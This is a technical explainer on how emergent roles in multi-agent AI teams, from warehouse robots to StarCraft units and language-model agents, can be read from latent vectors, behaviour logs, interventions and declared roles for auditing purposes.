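# Interpreting emergent roles in multi-agent AI systems: latent role assignments and auditable behaviour

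## What a role is when nobody assigned it

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act in the same environment, each with only a partial view of it. When the programs learn to work together, they often take on different parts of the work, even if the designer built them all alike and specified no division of labour. Researchers call these parts emergent roles. A role here is a pattern in what an agent does for its team that is stable enough to predict its later behaviour. For example, a robot has a role if its behaviour on Tuesday is a good predictor of its behaviour on Wednesday, but having cleared one aisle on Tuesday is not enough.

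Operators care about roles because a team can fail through how it divides its work, even when every agent works as built. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents this division as a mapping *M* from agents to roles. It defines role allocation failure as a team missing its goal because a required role is missing, too many agents take the same role, or a role falls to an unsuitable agent. The definition covers both assigned and emergent roles, but *M* is written down only when roles are assigned. When roles emerge, anyone who wants to know *M* has to work it out from the agents.

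### Four warehouse robots

The running example is an invented team of four identical robots, A, B, C and D, that work in a warehouse. Their two jobs are fetching goods from the shelves and clearing fallen boxes out of the aisles, and nobody told them who does which. The designer trained them in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. At every step, all four received the same reward, which was higher when orders went out on time.

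At each step a robot receives an *observation* (its own position and the boxes and robots its sensors detect) and produces an *action* (turn, drive, lift). Its *trajectory* is the ordered record of its observations and actions. Its *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that turns the trajectory so far into the next action, or into probabilities over actions. The network's *hidden states* are the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. In many designs they also carry the robot's memory from one step to the next. The *shared reward* is the number that all four robots receive.

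*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out in full the standard formal model of such a team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The model lists the agents, the states of the world, the actions and observations open to each agent, the probabilities that link them, one reward function, and a time limit or discount. It doesn't include roles, so a role is a feature of the solution that training happens to find. Roles can't be identified from the reward record either, because a shared reward measures how well the team did without recording which agent did what.

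Two common training practices make roles harder to see. Under *centralised training for decentralised execution*, the most common approach according to Amato, the learning algorithm may use everything in the simulator, including all four robots' histories and the true state of the warehouse. After training, each robot acts on its own history alone. Some components that shaped the division of labour, such as a central estimate of how good a joint action is, drop out at that point. With *weight sharing*, designers let all agents use one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Designers often do this, and A, B, C and D then run copies of a single network, so no robot has a separate network to inspect.

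The other kind of team is made up of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. Such agents observe text and act by writing it. Amato notes that in the best-known systems of this kind, the agents do not learn or optimise a reward, and people fix the rules of interaction by hand. Roles in these teams emerge mostly during the exchange, from prompts, messages and what the model learned in its original training. Unlike warehouse robots, these agents also leave messages and written reasoning that a person can read without special tools, though that text may not describe what the agent does.

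### Four senses of the word

Suppose the warehouse operator wants to know what robot D does. The designer has given each robot a small internal role vector, as *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) did for units in a strategy game, and a language model writes a status line for each robot on a wall screen. The operator can look for D's role in four places.

- A *latent role* is an internal variable or direction in an agent's network that stands for its role, usually a vector of numbers. D's vector lies close to C's, and C clears aisles.
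- A *behavioural role* is a group of similar action records, found by a person or a clustering method. D's record resembles nobody else's: it stands still near the central crossing for most of the shift. Anyone who sorts the logs will file it under "idle".
- A *functional role* is what the team would lose or do differently if this agent's contribution were removed or changed. When the operator takes D off the floor for a day, deliveries fall by a fifth. A and B had learned to pass the crossing on the side that D leaves open, and without D they block each other.
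- A *declared role* is the role an agent says it has, in a name, a message or its written reasoning. D's status line reads "fetching".

D is a clearer, an idler, a traffic marker and a fetcher, and none of these four readings comes from a faulty instrument. The network computes the role vector from observations, and C and D have similar vectors because both spend the day in the aisles. The log is accurate. The status line comes from a job queue that counts every robot as a fetcher by default. An operator who wants to forecast D's path tomorrow should use the log, and one who plans to sell D should look at how the day goes without D. Any statement of D's role needs to specify which sense of "role" it uses.

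The role vector is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an item, arranged so that similar items get nearby lists. *Clustering* sorts items into groups by how close they are to each other, with no labels given in advance. A person then has to name the groups, and may label a robot "idle" when it is directing traffic by standing still.

Real teams show the same separation. The self-organising language-model agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) chose their own role names. Eight agents produced 5,006 different names and 64 agents produced 5,010, with 54% of the names occurring exactly once. The agents invented a new specialisation for each task instead of settling into fixed positions. They declared many roles but had no lasting behavioural ones, because the name an agent took on one task did not indicate what it would do in the next.

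*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) gives a functional reading of roles. Grupen trained agents to play capture the flag using networks whose decisions pass through human-readable concepts, such as estimates about another player or a flag. He then overwrote the concepts and measured how much performance dropped. This is an *intervention*, which changes one internal variable while holding the situation fixed to see whether behaviour changes. One red agent performed worse only when he overwrote its concepts of its home flag and of the blue attacker. Its partner's performance depended on its concepts of both flags and both opponents. Grupen identified the first as a defender and the second as an attacker, though nobody had assigned these roles. The intervention directly shows which information each agent's play relies on, and "defender" is a sensible human name for the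 first agent's pattern.

### Why identical agents specialise

Copies of one network, trained on one reward, can act differently because a policy takes a history as its input, and each copy may have a different history. Amato makes this point about weight sharing and adds that designers can feed each agent its own index number to encourage specialisation.

The clearest demonstration is a corridor experiment in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Two physically identical simulated robots start at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for one, each in front of the other's goal. Two recesses in the middle give just enough room for one robot to step aside. With a single shared network, the pair learned to solve the task, and their relative positions and velocities determined which robot took the "give way" role. Learning this took about 300 training iterations, compared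 with 20 for a pair with separate networks. Adding noise to the observations made the shared solution fail almost at once, while the separate networks still succeeded about 20% of the time at high noise.

Roles of this kind depend more on the situation than on the machine. If the two robots swap ends, the duty to give way can swap with them. An operator who writes "robot A yields" in a handbook has only recorded the result of where A happened to be standing. Records can also make similar agents look different. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of one agent that turns right when it sees an obstacle on its left, and another that turns left when it sees one on its right. Their logs look opposite, but both agents follow the same rule in mirror image.

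Where the inputs coincide as well, specialisation has nothing to start from. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit for this case. If *N* agents pick among *K* targets at the same moment, independently and with the same probabilities, the chance that they all pick different targets is at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1-\tfrac{N-1}{K}\right).$$

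Two robots choosing between two jobs take different jobs at most half the time. When four robots must each take a different aisle out of four, they succeed in at most 9 steps out of 100.

Yuan and colleagues then tested copies of one language model that had to collect coloured balls without exchanging messages. If two agents reached for the same ball, neither got it. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, and with the randomness of the model's output set to zero, the pair completed no episodes. The labels distinguished the copies but did not assign either one a ball, so both reached for the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Labels of this kind became useful once a reasoning scheme had each copy first divide up the whole scene and then take the part that matched its label. Across the full benchmark, that scheme succeeded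 in 99.6% of episodes, against 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. Identical agents therefore need some difference between them and a shared way of using it. Training supplied that shared way in the corridor, but language-model agents that do not train together have to get it from their prompts or from the scene.

Messages also make agents differ, though perhaps only weakly when the agents are copies of one model. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put language models into a group chat about a fictional project, with a prompt that held only the agent's nickname and those of the others. Two other models marked each message for five traits, including leading, agreeing and small talk. El Kandoussi compared the agents' profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the traits in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The average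 was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one model. Agents showed at least one trait in 64.3% of messages in a group and only 4.2% when working alone, but much of that gap is close to automatic because an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with. The study, a preprint by one independent researcher, supports the claim that copies stay fairly alike in conversation, but it is weaker evidence about roles because it measured styles of talk and not who did which work.

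### Assigned and emergent roles

Many language-model teams avoid the problem because a designer specifies their roles and responsibilities before the task starts. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls this static role allocation and contrasts it with systems in which roles emerge and change during the work. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the two as ends of a range. They add that the distinction is not absolute, since systems with assigned roles regularly behave in ways nobody designed.

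Not every part of an assigned role affects what an agent does. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports that the Planner in a three-agent team wrote a plan and the Executor computed, but that both computed the same quantities when the role clauses were deleted from the prompts. For the model gpt-oss-120b, the measured rate of collapse in the division of labour rose from 0.118 to 0.821, though the second figure is based on only 106 cycles. The change came from the Planner, and the division had depended on a single prohibition in its instructions. This fits the Leader and Follower result, since a title alone does little to divide the work but one concrete restriction can do a great deal. Even when a designer has assigned the roles, the prompt records what the designer intended, and somebody still has to check which parts of it match the agents' behaviour.

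### Measuring a division of labour

Leave D's odd case aside and suppose that the warehouse log holds a thousand completed jobs, half of them fetching and half clearing. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a person is about the next entry before looking. For jobs *t* with probabilities *p(t)* it is

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t),$$

which comes to 1 bit for an even split between two jobs and 0 if every entry is the same. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which that uncertainty shrinks, on average, once the person learns something else, such as which robot did the job. If A and B always fetch while C and D always clear, the robot's letter settles the matter and the mutual information is 1 bit. If every robot does both jobs equally often, the letter is useless and the figure is 0. If each robot keeps to its usual job nine times in ten, the figure is about 0.53 bits.

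The mutual information depends on the period it covers. If the pairs trade jobs at noon, the morning and afternoon logs each give 1 bit, but the log for the whole day gives 0. Mutual information also doesn't show causation. D's role vector might share a full bit with D's job because the vector steers the robot, or because both depend on the robot's position. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention.

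### What an auditor needs

In an *audit*, people check a claim about what agents did against records that others can inspect again. Auditing latent roles requires saved internal states, behavioural roles require action logs, functional roles require the means to rerun or alter the team, and declared roles require transcripts. An operator who kept only the status lines can therefore audit only what the agents declared.

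Anyone who has to answer for a team like this needs to know whether a person can read the roles at all, meaning that a second reader with the same records would divide them the same way. They also need to know whether the reading supports a claim about conduct that could turn out false. A reading can pass the first test but fail the second. Every reader of D's vector will agree that it lies next to C's, but the natural conclusion, that D clears aisles, is wrong according to the log. An auditor can use a claim like "When aisle 4 blocks, C will reach it before A does", because it could be proved wrong the next time that aisle blocks.

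## Reading a role vector built into the agents

The most direct way to find out an agent's role is to read a variable that the designer built in for that purpose. The designer reserves a short list of numbers in each agent's network and connects it so that it affects the agent's actions, but training determines which numbers correspond to which behaviour. An operator can then print this list, the latent role, at every step. How well it describes what the agent does depends on what goes into the list and what the training objective rewards.

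The approach goes back to ROMA, the 2020 method that gave the warehouse robots their role vectors. Wang and colleagues wanted roles that were dynamic (they change with the situation), identifiable (they carry enough information about an agent's behaviour) and specialised (agents with similar roles work on similar sub-tasks). The network's architecture makes the roles dynamic. For the other two properties, Wang and colleagues added terms to the training objective, though the identifiability term does something different from what its name suggests.

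### From observation to action

At each step, a robot built on ROMA goes through four operations:

1. A small network called the *role encoder* takes the robot's current observation and outputs a mean and a spread for each of three numbers.
2. The program draws the three numbers at random from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with that mean and spread. They are the role vector.
3. A second network, the *role decoder*, takes the role vector and outputs weights for part of the robot's action network. Engineers call a network that produces another network's weights a *hypernetwork*.
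4. The action network assigns a value to every available action, and the robot takes the action with the highest value.

In symbols, for agent *i* at step *t*,

$$(\mu_i^t,\sigma_i^t)=f(o_i^t;\theta_\rho),\qquad \rho_i^t\sim\mathcal N(\mu_i^t,\sigma_i^t).$$

Here $o_i^t$ is the current observation, *f* is the role encoder with weights $\theta_\rho$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread, and $\rho_i^t$ is the role vector.

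The action network has an input layer, a memory unit of 64 numbers and an output layer. According to the paper's appendix, the decoder uses the role vector to supply the weights of the output layer only, so the role vector sets how a robot turns its memory into action values. Two robots with identical role vectors can still act differently if their memories differ.

The central network that combines the robots' action values into a team estimate is used only during training. The encoder and decoder stay in use afterwards, so the role vector can still be read while the robots work.

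### The two role losses

A *loss* is a quantity that training tries to make small. If the only loss came from the team's reward, the role vector could hold any information that helped the team, or none. Wang and colleagues therefore added one loss for each property they wanted.

For identifiability, they set out to maximise $I(\rho_i^t;\tau_i^{t-1}\mid o_i^t)$. This is the mutual information between the role and the agent's past trajectory for someone who already knows the current observation. Nobody can compute it directly for networks of this kind, so they trained a third network, the *trajectory encoder*, to guess the role from the trajectory, and minimised the error of the guess:

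$$\mathcal L_I=\mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho_i^t\mid o_i^t)\,\big\|\,q_\xi(\rho_i^t\mid\tau_i^{t-1},o_i^t)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathbb E$ is an average over stored past experience, and the trajectory $\tau_i^{t-1}$ runs up to the previous step. The role encoder produces the Gaussian $p$, and the trajectory encoder, with weights $\xi$, produces $q_\xi$, an estimate of $p$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero when they are identical.

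For specialisation, the idea is that any two agents should either have similar roles or behave quite differently:

$$\mathcal L_D=\mathbb E\Big[\|d\|_F-\sum_{i\neq j}\min\{q_{ij}+d_{ij},\;U\}\Big].$$

The average is over the team's stored trajectories and observations and over roles drawn from the encoder. The term $q_{ij}$ stands for $q_\xi(\rho_i^t\mid\tau_j^{t-1},o_j^t)$ and is high when agent *i*'s role would also be a plausible guess from agent *j*'s record. The score $d_{ij}$, from another network, measures how dissimilar the two agents' trajectories are. The matrix $d$ holds these scores for every pair, and the Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of their squares. *U* is a ceiling. In practice, the program rescales both terms inside the braces to run from 0 to 1 and sets *U* to 1.

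In the warehouse, if D's role would be a plausible guess from C's record, the first term for that pair is close to 1 and reaches the ceiling by itself. If A's role would be a poor guess from C's record, the pair can reach the ceiling only with a high dissimilarity score, which increases the norm. The loss is therefore lowest when there are only a few distinct kinds of role, each with clearly different behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that without the dissimilarity term, every agent would end up with the same role and policy.

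However, nothing outside the system determines which behaviours count as different. The dissimilarity network learns only from this loss, which raises its score wherever two roles match badly. Wang and colleagues suggest using a threshold on the score to decide when a trajectory counts as a role. On a StarCraft map with three types of unit, the average score was 0.956 between units of different types and 0.078 between units of the same type. This separation is very clean, but it isn't independent evidence of different behaviour because training fitted the score to the roles.

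The full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{TD}+\lambda_I\mathcal L_I+\lambda_D\mathcal L_D,$$

where $\mathcal L_{TD}$ is the squared error in the team's estimate of its future reward. After a search over settings, Wang and colleagues fixed $\lambda_I$ at 0.0001 and $\lambda_D$ at 0.01.

### What the vectors tracked in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each learned agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The role vector has only three numbers, so the researchers could plot it directly.

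Their best-documented example is a battle of ten Marines against eleven. At step 1, the role vectors are arranged by position, while the Marines spread into an arc so that as many as possible can fire. By step 8, the vectors are grouped by remaining health. The healthiest Marines move forward to draw fire, and the others drop back and shoot from a distance. At step 19, both health and position matter, and agents with different roles take turns firing. The dead Marines' vectors form their own group, which grows as the battle goes on.

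The meaning of the vector therefore shifts within a single episode. The same region of the plot could mean "left end of the line" at step 1 and "badly hurt" at step 8. An auditor who works out what the regions mean from the opening seconds would have to check again before applying those meanings later in the battle. A latent role that follows position or health is also a weak predictor, since a Marine's starting place in the line is a poor guide to its health at step 8. The group of dead Marines shows that the encoder outputs a vector for any observation, even that of an agent that can't act, so a warehouse robot with a flat battery would also have a role vector.

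Some of the other plots match recognisable jobs. In one battle the enemy has Banelings, units that explode and damage everything nearby. The team learned to sacrifice Zealots one at a time to set them off. While Zealot 9 advances, its vector lies far from those of its teammates, who stand still. On MMM2, the map with three unit types, the first-step vectors were random when training began. After 6 million training steps, the vector of the Medivac, which heals the others, had separated from the rest, and the team began to win. The Marines and Marauders separated from each other over the next 4 million steps while the win rate kept rising. Unit type is the steadiest meaning of the vector that the paper documents, because it never changes during a battle.

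These readings come from snapshots that the researchers chose and interpreted by eye. They did not measure how much of the variation in the vectors comes from position, health or unit type. The three coordinates have no built-in meaning, and another training run could arrange the same roles along different axes.

### Which loss did the work

Wang and colleagues trained versions of ROMA on three maps, leaving out one or both losses to find out what each contributed. When they removed both, only the reward shaped the role vector. Adding the vector then hurt performance on two of the three maps, where the agents did worse than agents trained with QMIX, the method ROMA builds on, which has no role vector. On MMM2, the version with neither loss won no battles.

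The specialisation loss accounted for most of the improvement. The identifiability loss alone raised performance only slightly, though it made training steadier on some maps, including the ten-against-eleven battle. A version of QMIX with about as many weights as ROMA still performed worse, so network size doesn't explain the difference.

These comparisons hold within the paper, where Wang and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds (independent training runs from different random starting points). The win rates can't be compared directly with those in later work. In a note published with their code, Wang and colleagues explain that they used an old version of SMAC and that the latest version gives different scores for ROMA and the methods they compared it with.

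### Identifiable from what?

The identifiability loss performed weakly for a simple mathematical reason. The argument below is not in the paper but uses only its equations.

ROMA draws the role from the current observation alone. Once somebody knows that observation, the agent's past can't tell them anything more about the role, so $p(\rho_i^t\mid\tau_i^{t-1},o_i^t)=p(\rho_i^t\mid o_i^t)$. Putting this into the definition of conditional mutual information gives

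$$I(\rho_i^t;\tau_i^{t-1}\mid o_i^t)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(\rho_i^t\mid\tau_i^{t-1},o_i^t)}{p(\rho_i^t\mid o_i^t)}\right]=\mathbb E[\log 1]=0.$$

The first loss is meant to maximise a quantity that is zero before training starts and stays at zero whatever the weights are. Wang and colleagues confirm the premise in the appendix, where they derive the loss and write that the role distributions are independent of the local histories given the observations. They use this independence to simplify one term but do not conclude that the quantity is always zero.

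The program optimises a lower bound on the mutual information. When the role is drawn from the observation alone, that bound equals $-\mathcal L_I$. Reducing the loss to zero raises the bound to the true mutual information, which is also zero. This makes the estimate more accurate but adds no information about past behaviour to the role.

Suppose robot D arrives at the central crossing after an hour of fetching one day and after an hour of clearing on another. If its sensor readings are the same both times, the encoder outputs the same mean and spread.

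The loss can still have an effect, which depends on the input to the trajectory encoder. In the equations, this network receives the past trajectory and the current observation. It could then ignore the past, copy the role encoder and bring the loss to zero, and the loss would place no lasting constraint on the roles. The appendix, however, describes the input as the state of the agent's memory unit after the last time step. If the trajectory encoder gets only that memory, $h_i^{t-1}$, it can't see the newest observation, and even its best possible guess leaves an error of

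$$\min_{q}\mathcal L_I=I(\rho_i^t;o_i^t\mid h_i^{t-1}).$$

This loss measures how many bits the newest observation adds to the role beyond what the memory already predicted. Training the role encoder to reduce it makes roles change more smoothly. Wang and colleagues say they introduced the loss for temporal stability, and the steadier training in their tests is consistent with that effect. But a role vector that never changed and was the same for every agent would reduce the loss to zero, so any useful content has to come from the reward and the specialisation loss.

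The first loss also trains the trajectory encoder that the second loss uses to compare agents. The zero result does not apply to the second loss, because agent *i*'s observation may well reflect what agent *j* has been doing.

The role is still "identifiable" in a weaker sense, because someone who doesn't know the current observation can often guess the role from the past, which helps to predict what the agent is seeing now. For an audit, a ROMA vector is best treated as a summary of the present situation, filtered by what matters for action, rather than as a record of conduct. One practical advantage is that anyone with the encoder's weights and a log of observations can recompute the mean and spread for any step, even if nobody saved the agents' internal states.

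### Roles as restricted sets of actions

*RODE* (Wang, 2021), published a year after ROMA, groups actions by their effects and restricts each role to a subset of them. A *role selector* picks a role for each agent and revises the choice less often than the agent acts. Within a role, a separate policy chooses among the permitted actions. RODE outperformed the best existing algorithms on 9 of SMAC's 14 scenarios and transferred quickly to new environments with three times as many agents.

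RODE's roles are easier for people to interpret because each one comes with a list of permitted actions. If the warehouse robots used RODE, role 1 might permit driving and lifting, and role 2 driving and pushing. An auditor could then predict that a robot in role 2 will not lift anything until its role changes. A single lift in the action log before then would prove the prediction wrong. A RODE role also lasts for several steps, whereas ROMA draws a new role vector at every step.

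The list only limits which actions an agent can take. If both roles allow D to stop, it could stand at the crossing all day in either one, and the list would not show that its teammates depend on it. Each role's set of actions is also fixed. Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) argue in *R3DM*, a later role-learning method, that such roles prevent effective coordination.

### Roles from histories

ACORM, a method from 2024, makes the role a function of the agent's past. Goel and colleagues built R3DM on top of it and describe its workings in detail. One network compresses an agent's whole history of observations and actions into a list of 128 numbers, and a second turns that list into a role vector of 64. Every so often, a standard clustering method, *k*-means, sorts the compressed histories into a fixed number of groups. Training then pulls each agent's role vector towards the vectors of its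 own group and away from those of the others. Machine-learning researchers call this *contrastive learning*. The loss for a role vector *z* is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{\sum_{k\in K^+}\exp(z^{\top}Wk)}{\sum_{k\in K^+}\exp(z^{\top}Wk)+\sum_{k\in K^-}\exp(z^{\top}Wk)}.$$

$K^+$ contains role vectors from histories in the same group, and $K^-$ contains those from the other groups. *W* is a learned weight matrix used to score similarity. The loss is small when *z* is much more similar to the vectors in $K^+$ than to those in $K^-$.

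The objection to ROMA's first loss doesn't apply here because the role comes from the history, so two robots with the same current view but different pasts can have different role vectors. An auditor can also use the groups as a small set of labels instead of a cloud of points.

However, the loss is designed to pull groups apart, so well-separated clusters in a plot show that training succeeded. They would appear even if the underlying behaviours blended into one another. The designer also chooses the number of groups. Goel and colleagues varied it from two to eight on one SMAC map and found no statistically significant difference in final performance, although three groups learned fastest. An auditor should therefore not report "the team has three roles" as a discovery.

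A reader also needs a method such as t-SNE to plot 64-number vectors in two dimensions. The t-SNE algorithm is designed to keep neighbouring vectors together, but the distances between clusters in the plot mean little.

### R3DM and predicted behaviour

Goel and colleagues start from an example with two drones and two burning buildings. If roles come only from the past, drones that have seen the same things take the same role and fly to the same fire. They therefore wanted the role to be informative about what the agent does next. Their objective is in effect the mutual information between the role and the agent's next *k* steps, given the record so far. They derive this lower bound for it:

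$$I(\tau^{+};m\mid\tau)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid e)}{p(z)}\right]+I(\tau^{+};z\mid\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's history so far, and $\tau^{+}$ is what it observes and does over the next *k* steps. The agent's unknown role is $m$, one of a fixed number of roles. The compressed history is $e$, and the role vector obtained from it is $z$. ACORM's contrastive learning handles the first term on the right. The second is the information that the role vector gives about the next *k* steps, and it splits into an effect on actions and an effect on observations:

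$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{l}\log\frac{p(a_l\mid\tau_l,z)}{p(a_l\mid\tau_l)}+\sum_{l}\log\frac{p(o_{l+1}\mid\tau_l,a_l,z)}{p(o_{l+1}\mid\tau_l,a_l)}\right].$$

The sums run over the next *k* steps. Here $\tau_l$ is the trajectory up to step *l*, $a_l$ is the action taken at that step, and $o_{l+1}$ is the observation that follows.

Goel and colleagues convert both parts into an *intrinsic reward*, which the training program computes and adds to the team's reward. For the action part, the program compares the agent's action probabilities under its own role vector with their average over the role vectors of all agents in the team. For the observation part, the program trains two models to predict the next observation, one with the role vector and one without. The reward increases as the first model's predictions improve relative to the second's.

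The check on ROMA also raises a difficulty for R3DM. R3DM's theorems treat the role vector as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the compressed history. Such a draw can carry information about the next steps that the history lacks, because it affects what the agent does. But the appendix's description of the networks mentions no sampling step, only an ordinary network that converts the compressed history into the role vector. If the program works that way, the history determines the role vector, and the second term of the bound is zero. The proof of the bound also assumes that the compressed history has roughly the same probability whether or not one knows the history. This is a strange assumption, because the compressed history is a summary of that history.

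The action part of the reward avoids the problem in practice. To compute the average, the program keeps the agent's history fixed and substitutes its teammates' role vectors. This is an intervention, similar to the swap tests that check whether a latent role controls behaviour. If the resulting number were close to zero for robot D, D would choose the same actions whichever robot's vector it had, so its role vector would be useless as evidence about its behaviour. An operator could log this number alongside the vector.

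Goel and colleagues set *k* to a single step, so "future behaviour" here means only the agent's next move. The role vector is tied to that move and does not directly forecast what the agent will do after that. Predicting two steps brought no significant improvement, and predicting five or ten made performance worse. They suspect that prediction errors accumulate, and they acknowledge that the predictive models ignore other agents' actions and roles.

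R3DM raised final win rates by up to 20% on SMAC and its successor SMACv2, which randomises starting positions and unit types. The gains were largest on difficult maps. R3DM won about as often as ACORM on two of the five-against-five maps in SMACv2, and none of the methods learned very well on the ten-against-eleven maps. When Goel and colleagues removed the contrastive learning and kept the intrinsic reward, the agents still did better than ACORM, so much of the improvement came from rewarding roles for their effects.

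A comparison of single battles is more useful to an auditor than the win rates. At step 1, ACORM and R3DM both had clearly separate clusters of role vectors. By step 20, the ACORM agents from every cluster were attacking the enemy together, while one R3DM agent had lured three enemy units away and its teammates had split into two groups. This is only one illustrated episode per method, chosen by researchers promoting their own method, but it is enough to show that separate clusters don't guarantee separate behavioural roles.

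### Reading who attends to whom

ROMA and its successors describe agents one at a time, although much of a division of labour consists of how agents respond to each other. Robot D mattered in the warehouse because A and B steered around it. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to read such relations from the network. (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning.)

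In this work, the designer gives each agent one of three role labels: Strike for a unit that deals damage from a distance, Vanguard for a front-line unit and Support for a healer. In the SMACv2 tests, the labels follow the unit type. Only the convention between roles emerges in training, meaning whose state an agent in one role takes into account when it acts. Unlike the warehouse's reward, the reward here is 80% individual and 20% team average.

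Hong's agents use *attention*, a mechanism that gives each item in a set a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then blends the items in those proportions. The weight that agent *i* gives to teammate *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Qx_i)^{\top}(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The lists $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the two agents and include their role labels. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned weights, $d_k$ is the length of the lists they produce, and the softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Because both labels feed into the score, a reader can average the weights for each pair of roles and arrange them in a matrix. Hong calls it the role-routing matrix. For teams of three, averaged over five training runs, it looks like this:

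| Role of the agent | Weight on Strike | Weight on Vanguard | Weight on Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 ± 0.072 | 0.527 ± 0.072 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 ± 0.203 | – | 0.435 ± 0.203 |
| Support | 0.633 ± 0.200 | 0.367 ± 0.200 | – |

Each agent has two teammates, so an agent that treated them equally would give each a weight of 0.5. The Support and Vanguard agents give more weight to Strike, the unit that drives the fighting. Hong predicted from the meaning of the roles that Strike would attend mainly to Support, and counts the prediction as confirmed because it held in four runs out of five. The evidence is thin, because Strike's average weight is 0.527 for Support and 0.473 for Vanguard, and five tosses of a fair coin give at least four heads almost a fifth of the time.

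Hong's main measure of structure, the standard deviation of the matrix entries, is also weaker than it looks. Hong reports 0.246, against 0.055 for a similar matrix estimated from a plain network without attention, and describes the attention pattern as 4.5 times as concentrated. But the six entries in the table have a standard deviation of only 0.087, and calculating it for each run and then averaging could not give more than about 0.21 with the published spreads. The reported 0.246 appears if the three empty diagonal cells count as zeros. Counted that way, a perfectly even matrix with 0.5 in all six cells would score 0.236, so the comparison with the plain network is weak evidence of structure.

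An occlusion test gives better support for reading the matrix. Hong blanked out one teammate at a time in an agent's input and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. Within each row, removing teammates with larger attention weights changed the agent's behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.976 after an adjustment that makes rows comparable and 0.655 without it. The matrix is therefore a good guide to which teammates matter more to an agent, but a rougher guide to how much more they matter.

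In small teams, the attention design also won more often than the plain network with the same labels, taking 79.4% of battles against 48.0%. Up to a third of that gap may come from how the plain network handles empty slots in its input. The advantage faded as the teams grew. The win rates were 38.0% and 36.3% at six against six, and 11.0% and 6.0% at nine against nine, differences within or close to the variation between runs. According to Hong, the role-dependent pattern of attention still persisted at nine against nine, where Strike again favoured Support in four of five runs. With the plain network, the teammate whose removal mattered most changed from run to run and did not follow the roles.

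An operator could therefore find a readable convention in a team even when the team's results show no sign of one. A readable convention also does not prove that a team is competent, because the nine-agent teams with the persistent pattern lost about 90% of their battles.

The convention also depends on design details unrelated to the roles. When Hong removed a component that lets information pass between the descriptions of teammates, Strike switched to favouring Vanguard in four runs out of five, by 0.751 to 0.249. An earlier analysis of the full design, based on only three runs, had also pointed to Vanguard, but Hong withdrew that result after adding two more runs. The large spreads in the table likewise come from differences between training runs. An auditor has to compute the matrix from the team in service, because another team with the same design and labels may have learned a different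 convention.

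## Inferring roles from recorded behaviour

An auditor who can't open the agents' networks may still have a record of what the agents did. For the warehouse team, this is a log of positions, jobs and times. A log of this kind supports claims about behavioural roles. Getting from the log to the roles takes six steps:

1. Choose what counts as one record: whose behaviour it covers (the unit) and for how long (the time window).
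2. Choose the features, the numbers that describe each record.
3. Cluster the records by how close their features are.
4. Choose the number of groups.
5. Check that the same groups come back in fresh records.
6. Name the groups.

Naming comes last because a name affects how people read the evidence. Once someone labels robot D's group "idle", few readers will ask why D always stands in the same place.

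If the log already names each job, as the warehouse log does, the auditor can skip the clustering and measure the division of labour directly. This simpler case also shows how much the measurement depends on the time window.

### The division-of-labour index

The index comes from the study of animal societies. Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004), in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*, used it to quantify division of labour, and biologists have since applied it to bees, wasps and fish. For robots *R* and jobs *T*, the version used here is

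$$\mathrm{DOL}=\frac{I(R;T)}{H(T)}=\frac{H(T)-H(T\mid R)}{H(T)}.$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the jobs, and $H(T\mid R)$ is their remaining entropy given which robot did each one. The index runs from 0 for no specialisation to 1 for complete specialisation.

Suppose each robot completes 250 jobs in a shift:

| Robot | Fetching | Clearing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 225 | 25 |
| B | 225 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 225 |
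| D | 25 | 225 |

The team fetches half the time, so $H(T)$ is 1 bit. For someone who knows that A did the job, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1=0.137+0.332=0.469\text{ bits}.$$

The other three robots give the same figure, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits and the index is 0.53. The robots keep to their usual job 90% of the time, so the index should not be read as a share of time. It would be 0.28 if they kept to their usual job 80% of the time, and 0.92 if they did so 99% of the time.

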